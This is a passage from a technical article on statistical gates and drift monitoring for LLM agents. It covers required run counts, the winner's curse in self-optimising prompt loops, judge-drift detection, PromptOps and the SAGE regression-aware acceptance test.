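n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one run and Δ is the smallest gain worth detecting. The 1.645 limits the chance of promoting a useless change to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of promoting a change that achieves the gain. The test is one-sided because the gate only checks whether the candidate is better. With σ at 4.26 points and Δ at 3, n is 25 runs per version. At about $32 per run, the 50 runs cost about $1,600.

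| Runs of each version | Gain the gate must demand | True gain it detects 80% of the time | Cost of both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 15.0 points | $63 |
| 3 | 5.7 points | 8.7 points | $190 |
| 25 | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | $1,600 |
| 225 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point | $14,300 |

If the operator runs each version three times but keeps the one-point threshold, useless changes still pass 39% of the time. A single-run gate can be sound, but only if it requires a gain of about 10 points.

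Seven runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval is 4.1 to 14.0 criteria, so detecting a 3-point gain could take anywhere from 11 to 121 runs of each version. The 43% figure varies much less, from 40% to 47% over the same range. The first of the seven runs used a different search service for filings. Without that run, the standard deviation is 6.7 criteria.

Comparing other agents reliably also takes many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons of three runs favoured the weaker pairing 28 to 44% of the time, and they estimated that reliable comparisons would need 39 to 113 runs of each. Keeping the best of three programs, after rejecting any that broke the rules, did reliably give a better program. This doesn't help a controller,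 because it releases the agent rather than one of the agent's programs.

An operator can try to save money by repeating only the runs that show small gains. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a gate that accepts any gain above two standard deviations of a single run and reruns the candidate when the gain is smaller. If the rerun counts as confirmation whenever it also beats the incumbent's recorded score, a useless change still passes about one time in three, because an incumbent score that is low by chance is easier for both candidate runs to beat. The gate should rerun the incumbent as well. Sequential tests, which *PACE* uses, can stop early when the evidence is clear and still keep their error guarantee.

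All these calculations treat the 18 questions as fixed. Enough runs will show which version is better on those questions, but the result may not carry over to others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of error in a single version's score:

variance = (σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

N is the number of questions and R is the number of runs of each. σ_b² measures how much the success rate differs between questions, and μ_w measures how much the result varies when the same question is run again. Running each question more times reduces only the second source of error. On 99 programming problems, unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Pairing removes much of the error from differences in difficulty, but a change can still help on some questions and hurt on others.

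Based on the formula, the $1,600 would probably be better spent on running 450 different questions once than on running 18 questions 25 times. Both options take 450 answers from each version and leave about the same run-to-run noise, but the larger set covers far more kinds of question. Vals AI licenses a private set of 450 questions. The licence would add to the price, and an operator who has to write and check new questions might find repetition cheaper.

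### The rule written before the test

Galeone and colleagues left the gate unfixed and used it to filter changes. They judged the result on the nine held-out questions, under rules they wrote before testing either final configuration on them. They would compare three runs of the loop's last promoted configuration with three runs of the original agent. They would count an accuracy gain only if its 95% interval lay entirely above zero, and a saving only if the interval for the cost ratio lay entirely below 0.83, the ratio for the largest drop in cost between consecutive baseline runs.

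Writing the rule first removes choices people could otherwise make after seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many of them, including switching model versions, allowing more reasoning in one condition, and picking the statistical test that gives the desired answer. Galeone and colleagues also calculated a second significance test, but they decided in advance that it could not overturn a failure on the first.

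The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. A program draws nine questions at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two versions. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but they are probably somewhat too narrow because there are only nine questions.

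| Version and measure | Development questions | Held-out questions (95% interval) | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for cost: cost ratio | 0.33 | 0.34 (0.22 to 0.58) | Real saving |
| Tuned for cost: pass rate | −0.7 points | −3.7 points (−8.9 to +1.1) | Within noise |
| Tuned for accuracy: pass rate | +14 points | +1.5 points (−5.3 to +7.2) | Within noise |
| Tuned for accuracy: cost ratio | 1.29 | 1.08 (0.84 to 1.51) | Within noise |

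**Why the accuracy gain disappeared.** The accuracy session happened to begin with the run that scored 109, well below the seven-run average of 115.4, which accounts for about 4 of the 14 points. A new paragraph in the prompt then raised the score to 116, a gain no larger than the gap between two of the unchanged runs. In the second round, the loop added five rules about ambiguous financial terms, such as whether "interest" means gross or net, and the score reached 130.

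The next two rounds kept those rules, added further instructions and scored 113 and 117. The added instructions may have lowered the score, but the earlier 130 was probably a lucky run. On a question about Target and Walmart, the rule about interest had appeared to raise the score from three criteria to eight, but the score was three again in both later rounds, with the rule still in the prompt. Before the test, Galeone and colleagues had written that 130 came from a single run of a configuration whose true level they did not know.

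When a loop keeps whatever scores best, it selects lucky scores as well as good changes, which is called the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and checked the results on 600 separate items. After 11 to 20 rounds, the loops overstated their gains by an average of 13.6 points when they selected on 16 items and 1.7 points when they selected on 256. The finance agent's gain shrank by 12.6 points with 18 questions, although its loop ran for only four rounds and each question has several criteria.

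Gains shrink in the same way when agents rewrite all their own code. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build the software through which they play puzzle games, then revise it twice. Across 27 attempts, the revisions raised scores by 8.4 points on the five games the models learned from and by 2.8 points on twenty others, where the interval included zero. The models never chose to keep the previous version.

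Averaging several runs during the search may help. In *ParetoSaddler* (2026), an optimiser that ran each candidate three times reached 79.6% quality on held-out tasks, while one that ran each candidate once reached 77.0%. But the reported spread for the single-run optimiser is 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Hu and Tang found that, over whole sessions, stricter acceptance rules did not beat simply keeping each change that improved the score. They recommend scoring the first and last versions on fresh items. With 64 such items, the reported gain was right on average, though a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

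**Why the saving lasted.** The cost session's first change switched the reading of filings from Sonnet 4.5 to the cheaper Haiku 4.5 and cut the bill by 56%, far more than the bill varied by chance between runs. The loop later promoted two prompt changes with apparent savings of 16% and 10%, both within the range of the unchanged runs. One told the agent to combine its questions about each document. The same instruction had saved almost nothing when it was in a tool description. Galeone and colleagues conclude that its location made the difference, but two single runs are too little evidence for that.

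The cheaper version may also be less accurate. "Within noise" means that the test did not establish a loss, and the interval includes a loss of almost 9 points. On a question about Pfizer's disclosures, the cost of three runs fell from $22.34 to $3.95, but the criteria passed fell from 33 of 39 to 26. An operator who could accept a loss of at most 3 points should defer this candidate and test more questions.

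### How an average can approve a dearer agent

The cost gate in this study compares total bills. Some gates instead calculate the cost ratio for each question and take the geometric mean:

geometric mean = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the new cost of a question divided by its old cost. Every question has equal weight, whether it costs ten cents or ten dollars. Galeone and colleagues constructed a case from the costs of one baseline run. Suppose a change makes the 12 cheapest questions 30% cheaper, makes the three dearest 60% dearer, and leaves the other three alone. The geometric mean is

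(0.7¹² × 1.6³ × 1³)^(1/18) ≈ 0.853

The gate therefore records a saving of about 15%, while the actual bill rises by 11%.

This can happen without any change to the agent. Between the fifth and sixth baseline runs, the total cost rose by 4%, but the geometric mean was 0.924, a 7.6% fall. A gate that required a 5% fall in the geometric mean would have promoted the more expensive run. An operator who wants to spend less should test the total cost and check the most expensive questions separately.

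### One agent, nine questions and an interested party

The study covers one agent and nine held-out questions, two of which no version solved. Galeone and colleagues did not compare their LLM judge with human graders or a second judge. The accuracy results are therefore less certain than the costs, which come from providers' prices. The study also had no control group, such as a loop that makes changes without reading the failure records, so the saving is not evidence that the diagnosis helped. For the accuracy test, they reused the original agent's earlier runs, so any change at the model's provider between the two tests would have affected only the changed agent's results.

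All six authors work at Alomana, and the loop they tested is the company's own. They describe AloLab as a black box that they configured but did not modify. Four of them had written in May that they developed it (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026, *When Correct Isn't Usable*). To their credit, they fixed the rules in advance and published the failed accuracy result. The size of the saving still depends on the choice of agent. Reading filings accounted for 88% of the original agent's bill on the held-out set, so moving that work to a cheaper model saved an unusually large amount. An operator who already uses a cheap model for such work should expect a much smaller saving.

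## PromptOps and drift monitors: deciding when to re-evaluate

A deployed system's score varies between runs, as the finance agent's did, and its environment changes too, so a controller has to decide which drops in the score to respond to. Re-evaluating after every drop wastes money and gives a loose release gate more chances to promote a useless change, but waiting too long leaves users with a faulty system.

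### Four reasons for a falling score

The requests may have changed. Suppose the food-delivery company starts selling groceries. Customers ask the refund assistant about bruised fruit, which its prompt doesn't cover, and the average score falls even though the assistant handles cold meals as well as ever.

An outside provider may have changed the model without renaming it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite measurements in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. This measure counts a correct program as a failure if a line of explanation attached to it stops it from running. In their own trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect the provider silently changed its infrastructure, but chance is also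 a good explanation because they ran each prompt only three to five times. If a model gets a function right 80% of the time and is run four times a day, there is about a 24% chance that every run will pass one day and at least one will fail the next.

A tool or index may have gone wrong. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that monitors search and recommendations at the US retailer Target. The system exposed an error in a statistical calculation that spoiled recommendations for some rarely bought products, and a source of filler items that placed an adult horror paperback beside a children's board book. A shopping assistant that relied on those recommendations would give worse answers even if its model and prompt had not changed.

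Finally, the judge may have changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the same model rescore the same replies under a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell on four of five criteria, by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An operator who has saved old requests, replies and tool results can separate these causes by replaying them.

| Cause | Old replies, scored again | Old requests with saved tool results | Old requests with live tools |
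|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Provider's model update | Same score | Score changes | Score changes |
| Changed tool or index | Same score | Same score | Score changes |
| Changed judge | Score changes | Score changes | Score changes |

A difference counts as a change only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs, so the replays need to be repeated too. Saved tool results stop working once the agent makes a call that isn't in the record.

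Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping such tests by risk and giving each group its own limit. In their coding assistant example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must always be valid, and a security audit must find no problems. Separate limits help because a change may affect only one group. In their trial, structured output tasks drifted more than database and authentication tasks. A breach triggers a review before the operator adopts the new model. However, a silent update is already live when the test fails, so the operator can avoid it only by switching to a fixed model version or another fallback.

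### A detector with two baselines

Every four hours, MOSS samples products and uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, to score each recommendation from 1 to 10. It records the average score and the alert rate, the share of recommendations that score 3 or less. It keeps separate histories for related items, bundles and substitutes, and makes two comparisons after each run.

| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
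|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | Latest run against the past 7 days | Score down 1.5, or alert rate up 15 points | Score down 2.5, or alert rate up 25 points |
| Gradual decline | Past 7 days against the past 30 days | Score down 1.0, or alert rate up 10 points | Score down 2.0, or alert rate up 20 points |

Seven days contain about 42 runs, enough to smooth out an unusual one. A sudden rise of 2 points also triggers an alert, because it is more likely to come from bad data than from a real improvement. The system sends no drift alerts until it has three days of history.

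Nesen and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds by judgement and have yet to measure the delays and false alerts. Some arithmetic shows what the thresholds would miss. If the score falls by d points every day, the 7-day average lags the current score by about 3.5d and the 30-day average by about 15d. The gap between them settles at

15d − 3.5d = 11.5d

This reaches the 1.0-point warning level only if d is at least 0.087, or 2.6 points a month. The average for related items was 5.26 in a typical run, so it could fall to about 2.7 in a month without a warning from the score rule, though the alert rate might reveal the problem.

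A smaller sudden drop can also go undetected. A permanent fall of 1.2 points is too small to trigger the abrupt check. A week later, the gap between the two averages is 1.2 × 23/30, or 0.92 points, just below the warning level. The gap then shrinks as the low scores fill the 30-day window, and after a month both averages reflect the lower quality. An operator should therefore also compare current scores with a fixed reference, such as the first week after the last promotion.

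The same thresholds can be too sensitive for small samples. The typical run included 247 recommendations for bundles, with an alert rate of 38.5%. If the recommendations were independent, the standard error would be 3.1 points. But recommendations for the same product tend to be good or bad together, and in another MOSS experiment this roughly doubled the standard error. With the same correction, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and a 15-point rise occurs by chance in roughly 1% of runs. At 42 runs a week, that is a false warning about every two weeks. Related items, with 1,065 recommendations per run, would almost never cause one.

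An average can also hide a local fault, as it did with Anthropic's misrouted requests. If every recommendation failed in a tenth of the sample for related items, the alert rate would rise by less than 7 points and neither check would trigger. Target's staff found the calculation error because alerts on individual items clustered in a few categories. A controller should therefore track each category separately, although smaller groups need wider thresholds.

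### Did the product change, or the judge?

Both MOSS checks would trigger if the judge became stricter, just as they would if the recommendations got worse. MOSS records the judge's name with every run, but a silent update to the judge doesn't change its name. Li's monitor adds a way to tell a stricter judge from worse recommendations.

Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside 200 old replies, called anchors, that people have scored. For every five new items, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human one. A decline in the product's quality cannot affect this gap, because the anchors never change. The monitor responds only to changes in the gap, so a judge that has always scored 0.1 above the human raters does not trigger an alarm.

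The alarm works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. The monitor sets each stake before the next score arrives. While the judge stays the same, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100. Li runs ten sets of bets, one for each direction of change on each of five criteria, and raises the alarm when any set reaches 100 times its starting money. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitor runs. An operator can check the results after every score and stop at any time, and the limit still holds.

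Ordinary significance tests give no such protection. Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after every anchor score, using a rolling window. The test raised false alarms in 75% of streams with no change, as many as 27 independent tests would produce. Page-Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, had a false-alarm rate of 8% after calibration, but it detected the change in only 8% of streams when a more lenient model replaced the judge.

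A second set of bets tests for a fall in the product's own scores. If only the product alarm sounds, the monitor reports a change in the product. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, it reports a change in the judge. The monitor needs this waiting period because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product alarm first.

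Li tested the method on stored scores for chatbot replies and for summaries, using 60 simulated streams for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. With a 50-item wait, the monitor wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of the 120 chatbot streams where the judge switched to the stricter prompt, with or without a product fault. With a 300-item wait, it did so in 10. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the longer wait reduced these errors from five to none.

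The method is unreliable with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, and one anchor score per 20 items, the monitor attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge to the product. A controller that acted on those results would roll back a healthy product.

A "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a decline in the product, because the monitor is designed to report a judge change whenever both alarms sound within the waiting period. The operator then has to recalibrate the judge and check the product again. The monitor could also miss a judge that became stricter on only one topic, because it pools the anchors from all topics. If the company changes its idea of a good reply, people have to score the anchors again.

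### What monitoring costs

Li saves money by using two judges. A cheap model scores every item, and an expensive one, at eight times the price per call, scores only a sample. The sample corrects the cheap model's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimated quality = average cheap score + average (expensive score − cheap score) in the sample

Suppose the cheap judge gives 1,000 replies an average score of 0.80, and on 300 of them the expensive judge scores 0.13 lower on average. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. This method works best when the judges agree about which replies are better. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of the difference between them is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the expensive judge's scores. For helpfulness, r was 0.81 and the factor is 0.38, so the method needs far fewer expensive scores than using the expensive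 judge alone. For verbosity, r was 0.23 and the factor is 1.54, so the cheap judge's scores add noise and it would be better to use only the expensive sample.

The operator can sample at a fixed rate, or start at a low rate and raise it as evidence of a fault builds up. Li compared both methods on a difficult fault, in which creative-writing replies became less helpful but the cheap judge still scored them highly.

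| Use of the expensive judge | Cost, relative to judging every item | Streams in which the fault was missed | Median delay when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 2% | 21% | 95% | 750 items |
| Rising from 5% | 23% | 82% | 710 items |
| Rising from 10% | 28% | 53% | 706 items |
| Fixed at 10% | 24% | 98% | 789 items |
| Fixed at 20% | 33% | 50% | About 660 items |
| Fixed at 30% | 43% | 28% | About 585 items |
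| Every item | 100% | 2% | 327 items |

Li writes that every version of the detector catches the fault at 21 to 43% of the full cost. That is too generous, because the 21% setting found the fault in only three of 60 streams, and sampling that started at 1% never found it. The detection delays also leave out the streams in which the monitor found nothing, which makes the lower-cost settings look better than they are.

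The monitor raised no false alarms at any of the 16 settings tested, but with 60 streams per setting, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. Separating the topics was essential, because a monitor that pooled them never found this fault when it sampled 10, 20 or 30% of items.

These costs cover only the product monitor. Adding the anchors to the 30% sample brings the total to about 64% of the cost of judging everything. At Li's prices, judging a million items with the expensive model costs $1,560, compared with about $670 for the 30% sample and about $1,000 for the sample with anchors. A small operator has little reason to economise, because judging 1,200 items in full costs $1.87, though long conversations would cost more than the short ones Li assumed.

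### PromptOps: revising the judge's prompt

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) automatically revises the prompt of an LLM judge that scores a shop's chatbot, rather than only raising an alarm. The same steps could maintain the chatbot's own prompt. The system stores each conversation, the judge's score, any human feedback and every earlier prompt, and four components use this history.

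The Controller only decides when to start a revision, which is one part of what a full controller does. It can follow a schedule, with revisions after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 items, each gap about 1.5 times the last. Alternatively, it can start a revision when the judge's average error over a window of the latest 20 or 50 items reaches a threshold. It then empties the window and waits for it to fill again.

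The Dispatcher chooses the optimisation method, or several to run in sequence. The Sample Selector chooses the cases. By default, it uses the cases since the last revision to write new prompts and the batch before those cases to test the prompts.

The Optimizer then writes and tests the new prompts. Some methods rewrite the instructions or choose examples to include in the prompt. Another, Rubric Synthesis, uses a stronger model to write twelve new scoring guides, tests them alongside the current one and keeps the best. This is a weak test of whether a new guide is better than the current one. The smallest version compares all thirteen guides on only five cases. If they were equally good, the current guide would be kept about one time in 13, ignoring ties.

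#### Recovery after a shift

Kleinkop and colleagues tested the system on German and English shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each stream contained 500 turns. They ran two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, and measured the average distance between each judge's score and the human one (lower is better).

No optimiser was best for both judges. Of 23 set-ups, only two gave an efficient combination of cost and accuracy with both judges, and those two used Rubric Synthesis. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. For Gemma 4, a method called SIMBA used 18.7 million tokens per stream, or about 37,000 per turn, and a larger version used 26.3 million per stream with no further gain.

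In another experiment, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. Before the change, the revised prompts did much better than the original. Afterward, their advantage shrank in all twelve set-ups tested, and in some they did worse than the original. By the last 83 items, after two more revisions, they were ahead again in all twelve, though in most their advantage was smaller than before the change.

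In the worst case, a revision made the error larger. With GPT-5.4-nano on one type of stream, the medium version of Rubric Synthesis had an error of 0.36 just before the shift and 1.10 just after it. After the revision at item 265, the error rose to 1.33, about twice that of the original prompt. It fell to 0.44 only after the revision at item 417.

Kleinkop and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that the prompts had become too specialised to the earlier cases. The default choice of test cases probably contributed. At item 265, the system wrote new prompts from items 164 to 265 but tested them on items 96 to 163, which all came from before the shift, so it chose the prompt that best suited the old conditions. At item 417, half of the test cases came from after the shift. A controller that responds to drift has to test on recent cases as well as the older ones that protect earlier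 repairs.

The experiment never tested the new prompts on the early items, so it is unknown whether the revisions broke old cases. An operator could check with a paired comparison, using the stored history to run both the final prompt and the one in use just before the shift on the first 214 items.

#### Comparing the triggers

Kleinkop and colleagues compared the schedule with the error threshold on one type of stream, using GPT-5.4-nano and two optimisers. One of these, GEPA, rewrites the prompt after a model has reflected on its mistakes.

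| Trigger | Average error with GEPA | Average error with Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Last 20 items, threshold 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 items, threshold 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Last 50 items, threshold 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 50 items, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The short window with the lower threshold was the most accurate, but it triggered the most revisions. A 20-item window allows up to 25 revisions in a stream and a 50-item window up to 10, whereas the schedule makes six. The lower threshold was below the judge's average error in every set-up, so the window would often have triggered a revision soon after it filled. The gain may come largely from revising more often, so a fairer test would give the schedule the same number of revisions.

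The results are also uncertain, because each figure comes from three streams and the paper elsewhere gives an error of 0.55, not 0.59, for what appears to be the same schedule with GEPA. If 0.55 is correct, the two 50-item settings would barely improve on that schedule.

The tests also assume that accurate human ratings arrive immediately after every turn. Real feedback is late, sparse and often wrong. If people rate one conversation in 20, collecting 20 ratings takes 400 conversations, so a trigger that seemed fast in the experiment could take days to fire.

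Each revision to the judge's prompt changes the judge, so later scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. If an operator used PromptOps alongside Li's monitor, a successful revision could set off the anchor alarm. The operator should store the judge's prompt version with every score and, after each revision, rescore the anchors and a sample of old replies to set a new baseline.

### Why an alarm does not justify promotion

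Even a correct alarm says nothing about whether a particular candidate is better. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied this problem in systems that classify network traffic as harmless or as an attack. Many such systems retrain on recent traffic after a drift alarm and deploy the result. The alarm compares new traffic with old, but the value of promotion depends on two models:

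value of promotion = candidate's future accuracy − incumbent's future accuracy

When a drift monitor raises an alarm, the replacement model usually doesn't exist yet. The deployed model may handle the new traffic well, and a replacement may learn from too little of that traffic.

To see what happens after false alarms, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues triggered retraining at random while the traffic stayed the same. The deployed model had trained on 2,000 examples of each class and the retrained candidates on 512. Deploying every candidate lowered accuracy, averaged over the two classes, by 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 percentage points on three datasets. When candidates also had 2,000 examples per class, the average drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. When they gradually introduced real differences in traffic, even candidates with 512 examples per class improved accuracy by 8.90, 2.13 and 1.44 points.

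The effect of deploying every candidate also depended on how the candidates scaled the data. On one dataset with drift, deploying them all lost 4.95 points when they used the incumbent's old scaling rules, but gained 1.03 points on the same streams when each candidate calculated its own scaling. With the old scaling, a gate that compared each candidate with the incumbent on just 32 labelled examples recovered 5.56 points.

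The study doesn't show that every retrained model needs such a gate. When candidates had their own scaling and as much data as the incumbent, the gate added no average benefit. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, always deploying caused no net harm. In an earlier version of the experiment, 23% of the candidates that the small gate promoted were worse than the incumbent.

Prompt revisions are more often like the poorly supported candidates. An optimiser may write a new prompt from a dozen recent failures, while the current prompt has already handled thousands of conversations. If the alarm was false, or the current prompt still works well after the change, it is often right to keep it, but a loop that deploys after every alarm will always replace it.

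## SAGE: weighing what a change fixes against what it breaks

Many automatic optimisers decide whether to keep a candidate by comparing two average scores. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that revises an agent's skill, a short document of instructions that the agent reads before each task. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks, and a second model studies the results and proposes a few lines to add, delete or replace. The agent then uses the edited document on a separate validation set. If the average score rises, the edited document replaces the current one. If the score falls or stays the same, SkillOpt rejects the edit and adds it to a list of edits for the second model to avoid.

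Under this rule, the average score with GPT-5.5 across six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3% on held-out test tasks, and each run accepted only one to four edits.

But an average does not show what an edit broke. Suppose the refund assistant handles 160 of 200 tickets correctly. SkillOpt's rule accepts a candidate that fixes eight tickets and breaks two. It also accepts one that fixes 26 and breaks 20, even if the assistant now skips an identity check on all 20, because both candidates raise the total to 166.

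Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how much SkillOpt's accepted edits break. Their regression rate is the share of items solved with the current document that fail after an accepted edit. With the model DeepSeek-V4, it was 42.8% on OfficeQA (questions about office documents), 36.5% on LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) and 2.5% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Some of these losses are probably noise. In two identical runs of the finance agent, nine of the 120 criteria passed in the first run failed in the second, equivalent to a regression rate of 7.5%. Wang and colleagues give no such figure for an unchanged document, so it is unclear how many of the losses the edits caused.

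### The optimiser's curse

The second fault of SkillOpt's rule is the optimiser's curse, another name for the winner's curse that inflated the finance agent's score. Suppose k candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent. The best one will still appear to gain about

κ × σ / √n

Here n is the number of validation items, and σ is the standard deviation across items of the difference between candidate and incumbent. κ is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.87 for 20.

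Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran SkillOpt independently with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On mathematics problems, it scored 20 candidates on 50 validation items, and σ was 0.24. Luck alone should then produce an apparent gain of

1.87 × 0.24 / √50 ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 points. The run reported a gain of 6.0 points, and on 250 new problems the gain was 0.4.

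In the same experiment, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained 15.6 points in validation on a question-answering benchmark but lost 3.2 points on new questions. Luck is a poor explanation for such a large reversal, and a significance test on the same validation items would probably have accepted the edit too. Part of the reversal may come from a difference in baselines, since the validation baseline had a one-line skill document and the baseline for new questions had none.

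The size of the winner's curse depends on how an optimiser uses its test items. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) found that, for the same total number of items, the winner's score is much less inflated when all candidates are tested on the same items than when each has its own. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) describes an optimiser that compares candidate and incumbent on a fresh batch in every round, so a document that was lucky on one batch has no advantage on the next. This requires a steady supply of cases with known answers. SAGE instead reuses its validation set and changes the acceptance rule.

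### SAGE's three conditions

SAGE runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same validation items and ignores every item on which they get the same result. Of the rest, w is the number that the candidate fixes and l is the number that it breaks. The gate accepts the candidate only if all three of these conditions hold:

w − λl > 0

l / s ≤ τ

P(X ≥ w) < α, where X follows a binomial distribution with w + l trials and success probability λ / (1 + λ)

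Here s is the number of items that the incumbent solves. The operator chooses the other three values: λ (at least 1) is the number of fixes needed to make up for one break, τ is the largest share of solved items that an edit is allowed to break, and α is the significance level, often 5%.

In the simplest case, where λ is 1, the third condition is a one-sided exact McNemar test. If an edit does no good overall, each item on which the two versions differ is no more likely to be a fix than a break. The test therefore calculates the chance of getting at least w heads in w + l tosses of a fair coin. *PACE* applied a paired test to the same decision three months earlier, and SAGE adds the weight λ and the cap τ.

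When λ is 2, an edit's gains and losses balance if it fixes two items for every one it breaks. Two-thirds of the items whose results differ are then fixes, so the test uses a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time. For any weight λ, the probability of heads is λ / (1 + λ).

"At least" means that the calculation includes w itself. Wang and colleagues state that p is 1 when the two versions differ on no items, which is true only under this reading. A program that counted only outcomes above w would return p = 0 for every edit that broke nothing, so a single fix would be enough to pass.

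With λ at 1, five fixes and three breaks give p = 0.36, while eight fixes and no breaks give p = 0.004. The refund candidate with eight fixes and two breaks has p = 0.055 and narrowly fails at the 5% level. The one with 26 fixes and 20 breaks has p = 0.23. SkillOpt's rule would accept all four.

| Items broken | Fixes needed to pass at 5%, λ = 1 | Fixes needed to pass at 5%, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
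| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 13 | 24 |

At the 5% level, any edit that meets the third condition also meets the first, so the first matters only if the operator greatly loosens the test or turns it off. The cap, however, can reject a candidate that passes the test. Suppose a candidate fixes 34 refund tickets and breaks 18, which is 11% of the tickets that the incumbent handled correctly. With λ at 1, p is about 0.02, so the candidate passes the test, but a cap of 5% would reject it.

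### Choosing the weight

Wang and colleagues weight a break more heavily than a fix because they treat an accepted edit as permanent. An operator who can roll back edits has less reason to do this, although a bad edit still affects users until the rollback. It is better to base the weight, λ, on how much a break costs and how much a fix saves. If a newly broken ticket costs the food-delivery company $20 and a newly fixed one saves $5, λ should be 4. A candidate that breaks nothing then needs 14 fixes to pass at the 5% level.

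Using the same weight for every item is too crude for the refund assistant, because a skipped identity check does far more harm than a clumsy greeting. The cap has the same weakness, since it allows a few breaks regardless of which cases they affect. An operator therefore needs a separate rule for cases that must never break, such as those in a golden regression suite.

### Small gains rarely pass

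The table of required fixes implies that a small validation set can establish only a large improvement. Suppose an edit truly fixes 4% of cases and breaks 1%, a net gain of 3 points. If we ignore the cap, each rule has the following chance of accepting the edit.

| Validation items | SkillOpt's rule | Exact test at 5%, λ = 1 | Exact test at 5%, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
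| 200 | 97% | 48% | 11% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 90% | 34% |

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) found the same loss in experiments that tested several gates on edits with known effects, using 40 tasks per decision. The exact test at the 5% level accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, while a rule that keeps any edit with a higher score accepted it in 96%. A gain of 7.5 points on 40 tasks is three extra successes, and three fixes with no breaks give p = 0.125. At a 20% significance level, the test accepted the edit in 54% of decisions. However, the simpler rule also accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing.

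Rejecting too many good edits can leave the final system worse off. Hu and Tang compared whole optimisation runs on a question-classification task, with validation sets of at most 64 items for the exact test. When the loop kept only edits that passed this test at the 5% level, the two models finished 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than when it kept every edit that raised the score. The test made each decision safer, but the loop missed most of the available improvement.

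Large improvements pass easily. In one experiment, *PACE* planted a harmful instruction in the prompts of two small models, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A paired test accepted only that edit. The keep-if-higher rule accepted three or more changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them were not improvements. When the planted instruction was milder and removing it raised accuracy by about 18 points, the changes accepted by the *PACE* gate recovered about 14 of those points.

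SAGE keeps the incumbent both when an edit looks harmful and when there is too little evidence to judge it. Busany's distinction between fail and defer would be useful for separating these cases. If SkillOpt adds an edit that has had little testing to its list of rejected ideas, it makes the second model less likely to propose a change that may be good.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's rule using four models (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6) on five benchmarks. SkillOpt's optimiser proposed the edits for both, making the same number of proposals and using the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of SAGE without the significance test. The table shows results averaged across the four models.

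| Benchmark | Regression rate, SkillOpt's rule | Regression rate, SAGE | Score gain without the significance test | Score gain with full SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 34.8% | 0% | 12.3 points | 15.4 points |
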